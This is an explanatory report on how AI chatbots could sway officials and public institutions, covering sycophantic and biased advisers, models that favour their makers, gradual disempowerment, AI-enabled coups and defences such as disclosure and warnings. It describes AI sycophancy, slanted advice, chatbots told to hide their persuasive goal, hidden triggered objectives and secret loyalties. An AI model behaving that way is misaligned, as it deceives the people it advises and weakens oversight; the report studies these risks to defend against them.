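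These figures compare each mayor's final budget with the first draft, so they include any changes people would have made after talking with a neutral chatbot. The biased chatbots still had a clear overall effect compared with the neutral one, but some individual changes, such as the Republicans' small cut to spending on veterans, did not clearly differ from those in the neutral group.

These chatbots probably had more effect than Kalla's stealth chatbot because the mayors had asked for advice. On the budget task, 48% asked the chatbot for its opinion. When the same people used it to learn about obscure political topics in a companion task, only about 6% asked for its opinion. An official who asks an adviser to comment on a draft gives the adviser the same chance to influence the decision.

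The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative chatbot talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about a more equitable society.

Only 54% of the people who had a biased chatbot said afterwards that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that these people were less affected. This second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the groups were small and being persuaded may change whether someone sees a bias. People who said they knew more about AI than average were swayed somewhat less on a few of the measures.

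Real mayors have staff, opponents and voters, and they know more about their city's budget than someone recruited for an online study. The city in the experiment was imaginary, so the participants' decisions had no real consequences. Researchers had also told the chatbot to take sides, and the model it used is now very old. The experiment shows that hidden instructions to a chatbot can change the decisions of people who ask it for advice, but the size of the effect on a real official could be very different.

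### Do officials follow machines?

Studies with real officials have mostly tested older tools that produce a score or a prediction, and the results are mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, with the same result.

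Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Members of the public did this in the second experiment, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

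The civil servants faced a hypothetical decision. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed a randomised trial involving real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release people who had just been arrested. The judge saw a risk score for some cases but not others. In the preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the decisions.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks were free to overrule the system but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. This doesn't prove that they deferred too much, because nobody knows how often the system was wrong. But campaigners who investigated the system reported that clerks had too little time to question the results and worried about how their supervisors would react.

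Working conditions may explain the difference better than a general human tendency to defer to machines. A judge has authority, a tradition of independence and a reason to form a view of each case. A clerk with a queue of cases has to explain disagreeing with the computer but not agreeing with it. SweetREX, the deregulation tool pitched to the US housing department, created the same incentive to agree by prompting staff to enter reasons when they disagreed with it.

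None of these studies tested a chatbot. A chatbot gives reasons and answers objections, which could make its advice more persuasive than a score, but a careful official can check those reasons.

### Advisers that agree too readily

Unlike the adviser in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a sycophantic adviser has no preferred policy and agrees with whoever is asking. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, people who consulted a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted that model more.

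Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as highly biased. Neither study tested officials, who may be more used to flattery, although that wouldn't necessarily protect them.

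If an official thinks a policy has a 60% chance of working, and an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees, her confidence should rise to 86% (0.48 ÷ 0.56). If the adviser agrees with nearly everything she proposes, her confidence should stay at about 60%. If she mistakes that adviser for an independent one, she will be about 26 points more confident than she should be.

AI systems probably flatter users and agree with them mainly because of how they are trained. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2023 that the people whose ratings guide a model's training sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

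A sycophantic model strengthens whatever an official already believes, so unlike a slanted model, it doesn't push a government in one particular direction. It does the most damage when a leader uses it in place of colleagues who would have objected.

### AI systems already advising governments

Governments already use language models for work that junior officials used to do. The British government's AI incubator built a tool called Consult to analyse responses to public consultations. The model proposes themes, officials edit them, and the model then assigns each response to the themes. In 2025 the Scottish Government became the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials also analysed the more than 2,000 responses themselves, and the British government reported that their themes were nearly identical to Consult's.

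That is a better check than most public systems get, but the tool saves time only if officials eventually read less. Agreement on the main themes also doesn't show how the tool handles an argument that appears in three responses out of 2,000, such as a legal flaw that only a specialist would spot.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose AI system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and data on the laws' effects, and suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. Ministers and the country's rulers still have to approve federal laws. But choosing which amendments to suggest would give the system some control over the agenda, and officials who check its drafts wouldn't see the amendments it never suggested.

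Albania went furthest in how it described its AI system, Diella. The system began in early 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people find documents on a government website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public procurement "100% free of corruption". The president's decree made Rama legally responsible for what the virtual minister does. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. Anti-corruption prosecutors later investigated whether leaders of the state agency that developed Diella had rigged tenders. These are allegations, but they illustrate how an AI system that can't take bribes could still follow the instructions of a corrupt official.

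Some leaders use ordinary chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often consulted ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French rival, for a second opinion. His office said he did not share sensitive information. Earlier that year, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In such cases, usually only the person who asked for the advice checks it.

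### Does an AI adviser favour its maker?

When a government asks a chatbot how to regulate AI, the advice comes from a product of the industry it would regulate. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models protect the companies that made them. In a preregistered experiment, they gave 206 negative news stories about seven companies to 21 models made by those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 ways, including whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more and how regulators might respond. Other language models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company.

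Grok might describe xAI's scandals more kindly than other companies' scandals because it favours xAI or because xAI's scandals are milder. To separate these explanations, Finke and Casper also looked at how other companies' models described the same stories. They measured partiality as the extra favour a model shows its own company after adjusting for how kind the model is in general and how damaging each story is. The measure runs from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

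| Company | Partiality of its models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers, but there was no evidence that models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did. On the judges' scale from 1 to 5, the effect was about 0.6 points for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. An official would not notice a difference of 0.14 in one answer, but it could matter if thousands of officials asked the same model.

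The scores are relative, so they don't show whose account of a story is closest to the truth. A company's own model could be fair while its rivals' models are too harsh. No human scored the answers, although a separate check found that the judging models did not favour their own makers. Unlike the rest, the Claude models sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that their analysis deserved scepticism. But a keyword search also flagged doubts about bad news in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies.

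For each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least biased. This may reflect better training, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. The study also does not show that biased answers change anyone's decision. They might, because in Fisher and colleagues' study, emphasising one set of considerations was enough to change the mayors' budgets.

Herman and Chomsky's theory would predict the results for four of the companies but not those for the other three, even though Google and Meta have as much to lose from regulation as any company.

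### Error, slant or intent?

Suppose the summary of the heater letters puts asthma last again. To find out whether this is a random error, an official could shuffle the letters and ask for 20 more summaries. If asthma's position varies, its place in the original was an accident. If it comes last in 19 of them, the cause is consistent, though it may just be that few letters mention asthma. She could then test a set of letters that mention asthma and household costs equally often. If asthma still comes last, the model has a slant, at least on this subject.

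Detecting a small slant in an AI's advice takes far more testing than detecting a large one. Finke and Casper collected more than 4,600 answers from Anthropic's three models alone. Tests like theirs can also miss a slant that appears only in certain circumstances. For example, someone could train a model to pursue a hidden objective only when a particular bill comes up.

Evidence that a company intended a slant would have to come from the AI's instructions, its training data and records of who changed them, because output alone cannot show intent. In February 2025, for example, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without approval. The instruction is good evidence that someone intended a slant, but not that the company did.

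The evidence of intent is much weaker for partiality in general. Finke and Casper point to a passage in the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character, which asks Claude to be cautious about causing reputational or financial harm to Anthropic. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions and doesn't ask Claude to play down news about the company. The same document says Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. A company could also make a model loyal by accident, for instance by training it on text from employees who think well of their employer.

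Finke and Casper also raise the possibility that a model works out for itself that protecting its maker's reputation serves its own goals. Their experiment cannot test this, but researchers could do so by telling a single model, in some conversations, that a different company had made it. If the model then favoured that company instead, it would be responding to who it believes its maker is, although it might only be imitating how employees usually talk about their employers. If it still favoured the company that trained it, the training data would be the more likely cause.

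## Would institutions as a whole resist or give way?

Institutions survived biased advisers, hired campaigns and forged letters long before AI, because courts, voters or a later legislature can usually undo a bad decision. The larger worry is that AI could weaken all three at the same time, leaving nobody able to correct mistakes.

### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known version of this worry. Their argument requires neither a manipulator nor an AI system that wants power. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

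1. Institutions serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI will do more of the work, so institutions will need people less.
3. Without that need, votes and purchases will not be enough to keep institutions serving people.
4. Influence over one institution helps to change others, so the losses will reinforce one another.
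5. People will not reverse the change before they lose the means to do so.

If all five premises are true, people will permanently lose the ability to shape the decisions that govern them, even if elections still take place.

Suppose a city gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on residents' wages and 20% from data centres. Twenty years later, the shares have reversed. Residents still elect the council, but the data-centre owners can now bankrupt the city by leaving. Without anyone having to lie or break a rule, the owners get the cheap electricity they ask for, then spend some of the profit on chatbots that generate arguments for keeping it cheap.

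All five premises are empirical, but the last four are also forecasts. The best historical evidence on what happens when a government needs its people less comes from rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that relying more on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's antidemocratic effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

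Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The evidence therefore suggests that freeing a government from the need for taxes is more dangerous where democracy is weak, but does not always leave voters powerless. Even the richest oil state, however, needs people to staff its offices and its army. If AI replaced them too, the experience of oil states would understate the danger to democracy.

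There is little sign yet that employers need people much less. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that the American economy so far looks as it would with any other general-purpose technology. But employment figures could miss the early stages of that change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, institutions could drift from those values while people still hold all the jobs.

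### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops that make matters worse. They describe society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, but disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers at risk from AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

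This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but his examples also support the other side. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The writers won limits on the use of AI because studios could not make their programmes without writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. People may therefore have to resist while institutions still need them.

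People could also give up their leverage without resisting. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a spiral in which officials come to see human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more decisions to AI. They then lose the skills needed to challenge those decisions, although people keep their votes and formal authority. The account is speculative and set around 2049.

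An institution can depend on AI and still have power over how it is used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the danger at the point where people permanently lose the practical means to challenge decisions and change how AI is used. By that standard, an air regulator could let a model summarise every letter it receives and remain in control, as long as its staff could still read the letters themselves, replace the model and act on what they found.

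### Who controls the persuaders?

Power could also shift much faster, from the public to whoever controls the best AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign or lobbying firm with the most capable model could beat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented human advocates.

Buying a better model seems to give a fairly small advantage, since in the earlier British experiments model size added little to persuasiveness and extra training helped small models compete with larger ones. If both sides have a capable chatbot, the richer side probably gains more from reaching extra voters than from arguing slightly better.

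Companies that build the models have an advantage that campaigns cannot easily buy. They decide which arguments a model will produce and which requests it will refuse, and they already have an audience. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A developer could allow its model to write letters against the heater fees but not for them, and supporters would have to find another tool or write the letters themselves. However, the millions of people who encounter a slant may also notice it, as Grok's users did when they found the instruction about Musk and Trump.

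Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most extreme version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others, including soldiers and officials, to carry out their orders. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that need. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could put a secret loyalty into systems that a government believes are neutral, and those systems could pass it on to the models they help to build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI with superior abilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion and cyberattack.

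Whether an institution resists can depend heavily on people's reluctance to carry out orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, 190 legislators had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited this outcome to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. An AI system that obeyed Yoon and controlled the doors or the drones might have carried out his orders fully.

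The coup scenario requires AI that can reliably replace soldiers and officials, a government that deploys it without adequate checks, and rivals who cannot respond with their own systems. Nobody has shown that all of these conditions will hold. But such a coup would not require winning over the public, so evidence that AI barely moves public opinion does little to rule one out.

### Why institutions are hard to capture

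Someone who wants to manipulate a government into adopting a bad law usually has to get past several bodies that can stop it, which may include a committee, two legislative chambers, a president and a court. Opponents at hearings have an incentive to expose weak evidence. The procedure can take months, by which time most of a chatbot's effect on opinion will probably have faded. If the law passes anyway, voters can elect people who will repeal it.

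Suppose a misleading proposal needs approval from five bodies, and each has a 20% chance of being deceived. If the five judge independently, the proposal will pass about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). To have a reasonable chance of success, a manipulator would have to be far more persuasive than any system in the experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because organisations have to build products around a new method and then change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and work around production lines.

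Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. They also describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which for a sepsis patient meant the doctor had already spotted the problem. Failures like this make institutions cautious, and regulators can also require caution.

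These limits apply more to formal systems than to advice. A health service may spend years testing a diagnostic tool, but a minister can open a chatbot during a meeting, as Sweden's prime minister has in effect shown. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are two years old, and even a few minutes of use can matter if an official spends them on the recommendation at the top of a paper.

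*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues also assume gradual change, so slow adoption does not refute their argument. Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time to respond.

Giving many bodies a veto also makes it easier to block a good proposal. In the example above, a manipulator who wants to stop a sound law needs to mislead only one of the five bodies, and has a 67% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.8⁵). The South Coast campaign likewise aimed to prevent a rule.

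That weakness matters for gradual disempowerment, because stopping it would probably require new laws. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that veto points accumulated over decades have made it hard for the American government to act. They still prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, to emergency restrictions on AI companies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, not only for catastrophes. Kulveit and colleagues agree that institutions will have to adapt, but only Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to succeed.

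### When every body consults the same adviser

The once-in-3,000 figure depends on the five bodies making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in one case in ten, all five rely on the same model's analysis, which has the same 20% chance of being wrong. The misleading proposal would then pass about once in 50 attempts (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵), roughly 60 times as often. Adding five more bodies would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the cases in which they all rely on the same analysis.

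Some safeguards would survive this better than others. A waiting period still slows a decision when everyone agrees, and an election still takes place on its fixed date. The separation of powers depends much more on independent judgement, because a court can't correct a ministry's mistake if it makes the same one.

Adversarial hearings are somewhere between resisting and giving way. If a gas company and an environmental group ask the same model for their best arguments, they will get different ones, and each side will look for flaws in the other's case. But if the model doesn't know about a study, both sides might miss it.

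Voters can judge some results themselves, such as the price they paid for a heater. But they can't observe the 2,500 premature deaths that a rule might have prevented, so they depend on someone's analysis, which may come from the same model that advised the regulator.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

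The agreement was measured on test questions rather than policy advice, and some of it may arise because certain wrong answers tempt everyone, including people. Human officials also make correlated mistakes, since many went to the same universities and read the same newspapers. The important question is whether models would make officials' errors more alike than they already are, and nobody seems to have measured this in a working government. A second model would still help against faults specific to one company's models, such as the bias towards xAI that Finke and Casper found in Grok.

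### Could AI make institutions better?

AI could also help people influence institutions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a system designed to help groups agree (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that the legitimacy of public decisions depends on open discussion.

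Members of a small group write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones. Group members then rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

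The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The best statements reflected the majority's position but included the concerns of people who disagreed. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

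A preference of 56% is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Tessler has said that the system does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that is fair to everyone but factually wrong. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, warned in the *Guardian* that a minority might be too small to influence the statement but suffer most from the resulting decision. She also noted that participants do not get to explain their feelings to one another, and that doing so can build empathy.

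The system could also be used to manufacture consent. A group may find several different statements almost equally acceptable, and whoever configures the system could favour the one that suits them. Participants would see only that people like themselves had agreed. Showing them the rejected drafts and how people had ranked them would help.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried a related approach in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's proposals online, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise the results. Anyone with the data could check the summary against the votes. The exercise collected opinions for local planners but did not bind them, so it is better evidence that AI can help a city learn what residents want than that it changes the city's decisions.

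### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how similar the models' mistakes are. If the mistakes are mostly unrelated, adding another body or another model catches many of them. If they are closely related, a dozen safeguards could protect a government little more than one would. Researchers could test this by planting the same misleading evidence in the files of several mock agencies, some sharing a model and others using none, and counting how often all the agencies in each group approve the same bad proposal.

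The two sides also disagree about how quickly officials will come to depend on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to change over decades, but individual skills may decline sooner. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it, but in only 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting growths is very different from judging a policy. Still, the result gives some reason to worry that an office may be unable to return to its old methods, even if its staff once used them.

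Finally, the two sides disagree about whether people would see the damage in time to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of economic output, which might reveal that people were losing influence before the loss became permanent. Governments have withdrawn harmful automated systems before. Poland stopped using an algorithm to score unemployed people in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

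The Dutch benefits scandal took much longer to put right. It went on for over a decade before journalists and members of parliament forced the government to confront it, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The parents accused of fraud knew that the accusations were false and could show people the demands for money. If a regulator gradually stops weighing residents' interests, the residents may have no similar evidence to show.

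## Which defences reduce the influence?

Most proposed defences against AI influence try to give people evidence of that influence before a decision is final, such as a notice on a chatbot or a record of what an assistant told an official. Researchers have tested notices on thousands of people, but they have done much less to test protections for consultations and official advice. The case for these protections still rests largely on theory and a few incidents.

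### Labels that identify an AI

The simplest form of notice is to label a message as AI-written. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

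*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar test with live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies, chatted with a GPT-5.6 model for two to six turns, and rated the policy again. The chatbot argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, with instructions to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. It behaved the same way for everyone, and only the on-screen notice differed.

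| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label had no measurable effect, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards.

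Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label gave people no new information, since 98–99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI even without it. But this can't explain the earlier result. Only 31% of the Americans who saw no author thought that an AI had written their message, so the label told most readers something new and still didn't protect them. Knowing that a machine wrote an argument may not be much of a reason to reject it. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have offset any distrust of machines.

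The evidence is mixed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human.

Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The origin of a picture matters more than that of an argument because a photograph of a candidate taking a bribe is evidence only if a camera took it. But labels can also mislead readers. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubt headlines with this label even when they are true or a human wrote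 them. It also cites earlier work on fact-checking in which labelling only some false stories made the unlabelled ones more believable.

### Telling people what the chatbot wants

The longer notice cut persuasion roughly in half. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. People who read it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, although they kept chatting for slightly longer. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for it.

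The instructions disclosed in the experiment included an order to hide the goal, which is damning in itself, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that one line. A real campaign that had to publish its instructions would leave the line out. It could also train the slant into the model, so that the published instructions contained nothing incriminating. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit because a campaign could otherwise misreport its purpose, and they expect the notices to have less effect as people get used to them. Disclosing a purpose also can't deal with a slant that nobody intended.

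A general warning about AI persuasion doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one on 3,208 Americans before they talked with a chatbot that argued about politics. The warning was that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. The results, which have not been peer reviewed, suggest that people may need only a reminder that a chatbot could be arguing for one side.

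Participants in both studies read the warning just before the conversation, so it is unclear how long its effect lasts. Someone who sees a warning once, when installing an app, may have forgotten it by the time a campaign texts her.

### When warnings fail

Warnings and labels did not clearly reduce a chatbot's influence in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an ebook from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot that promoted those books. When people using the chatbot were warned and the books were labelled "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. That reduction could be due to chance, since the reported standard errors are consistent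 with a true reduction of anywhere from zero to about 12 percentage points. Even a 12-point reduction would remove less than a third of the chatbot's advantage over the search engine.

Perhaps the shoppers had little reason to resist. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others, and a shopper with no favourite lost little by accepting a suggestion. Someone with an opinion on immigration, however, has a view to defend. If this explanation is right, warnings may be weakest where people have no view of their own, such as when an official has to choose among forty unfamiliar software suppliers, but nobody has tested this.

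Warnings also seem to fail when the influence comes through a writing tool. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested subjects with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this, according to The Transmitter. Warned users answered back more often in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot study, but someone who accepts an autocomplete suggestion has no opponent to argue with and has partly written the argument herself.

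### The cost of making people suspicious

Warning people that an AI is biased can make them resist accurate arguments as well as misleading ones. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to correct it. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, next to a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. This warning made the correction 28% less effective. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 22.1% of those who read the warning completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4% of those who read no warning.

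A party could therefore use warnings to keep its supporters from learning that it is wrong. Orchinik and Rand's more careful warning accused no one of partisan bias and had no significant effect on trust in AI generally. But their chatbots argued about questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the study can't show whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad or just more stubborn. To find out, researchers would need to give the same warning before both accurate and misleading conversations and check whether it reduces the influence of the misleading ones more.

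In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, instructing the model to be accurate weakened its arguments for false theories and left its arguments against them almost as strong. But this defence works only if the person who writes the model's instructions wants it to be accurate.

### Checking who sent the letters

To work out how many of its 20,000 emails were real, the South Coast board's staff had to write back to the senders. A notice on a chatbot would not have helped with this. A board can discover a large fraud without checking everyone. If a fifth of the emails were false and staff got answers from 20 randomly chosen senders, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them would say they hadn't sent it (1 − 0.8²⁰).

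Getting answers is difficult. South Coast staff got only five, which lowers the chance of catching the same fraud to 67%, even if the five are typical of the rest. A campaign that creates its own email addresses can also answer the staff's messages. Replies are harder to fake when the board writes to the sender's home or calls a phone number it finds independently, but these checks cost more.

A stricter system would check every sender's identity before accepting a comment. This would block most comments from invented people, but it would also deter some real ones. A tenant might not want his landlord to know that he complained about the heating, and a gas company employee who supports the rule might fear for her job. Other people lack the documents or smartphone needed to prove their identity. An agency can limit the loss by verifying names privately and publishing comments without them,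 though the tenant would then have to trust the agency.

Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024 as a technical compromise. A trusted organisation checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. They can then prove to a website, without revealing who they are, that they are a person and have not already used the service under another name. The organisations that issue credentials would gain power over who can take part, and people could sell or lend theirs. A credential also doesn't show who wrote the text. Philip Morris's customers, for example, would have passed the check even when the company's tool added arguments they had not chosen.

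Agencies can also verify comments after they are filed. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended giving people a way to report comments filed falsely in their names. This lets agencies keep accepting anonymous comments, but it works only if victims find out, and few people check a regulator's website for false comments in their names.

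### Weighing arguments and asking people at random

A board could make forged letters less influential by weighing the arguments rather than counting the letters, much as American law already expects agencies to do. If 20,000 emails contained nine different arguments, the board would consider each argument once.

The board would lose some information, however, because an elected official has good reason to care whether a fee would hurt fifty households or fifty thousand. A language model can also write hundreds of different technical objections, and if the agency has to answer each serious one, a campaign can delay a rule without persuading anybody. Staff will probably use an AI system to sort that many objections, which makes the sorting system a better target for manipulation than the letters were.

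A board can survey a random sample of residents to find out how many people oppose a fee. A campaign that floods the board's inbox cannot choose who is sampled. Some governments also use random selection for citizens' assemblies, whose members hear evidence and discuss a question before making recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters supported repeal in a referendum the next year. This shows that an assembly can reach a conclusion the wider public accepts, but not that one could resist a determined manipulator. The assembly also took place before chatbots could argue with its members between sessions.

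Random selection is slow and expensive. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 to find about 110 members. People who accept an invitation may care more about the subject than those who don't, and organisers can correct only for differences they measure, such as age and education. With 100 members, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 10 percentage points. Whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing papers can influence an assembly, so it needs the same protection from biased advice as a minister does.

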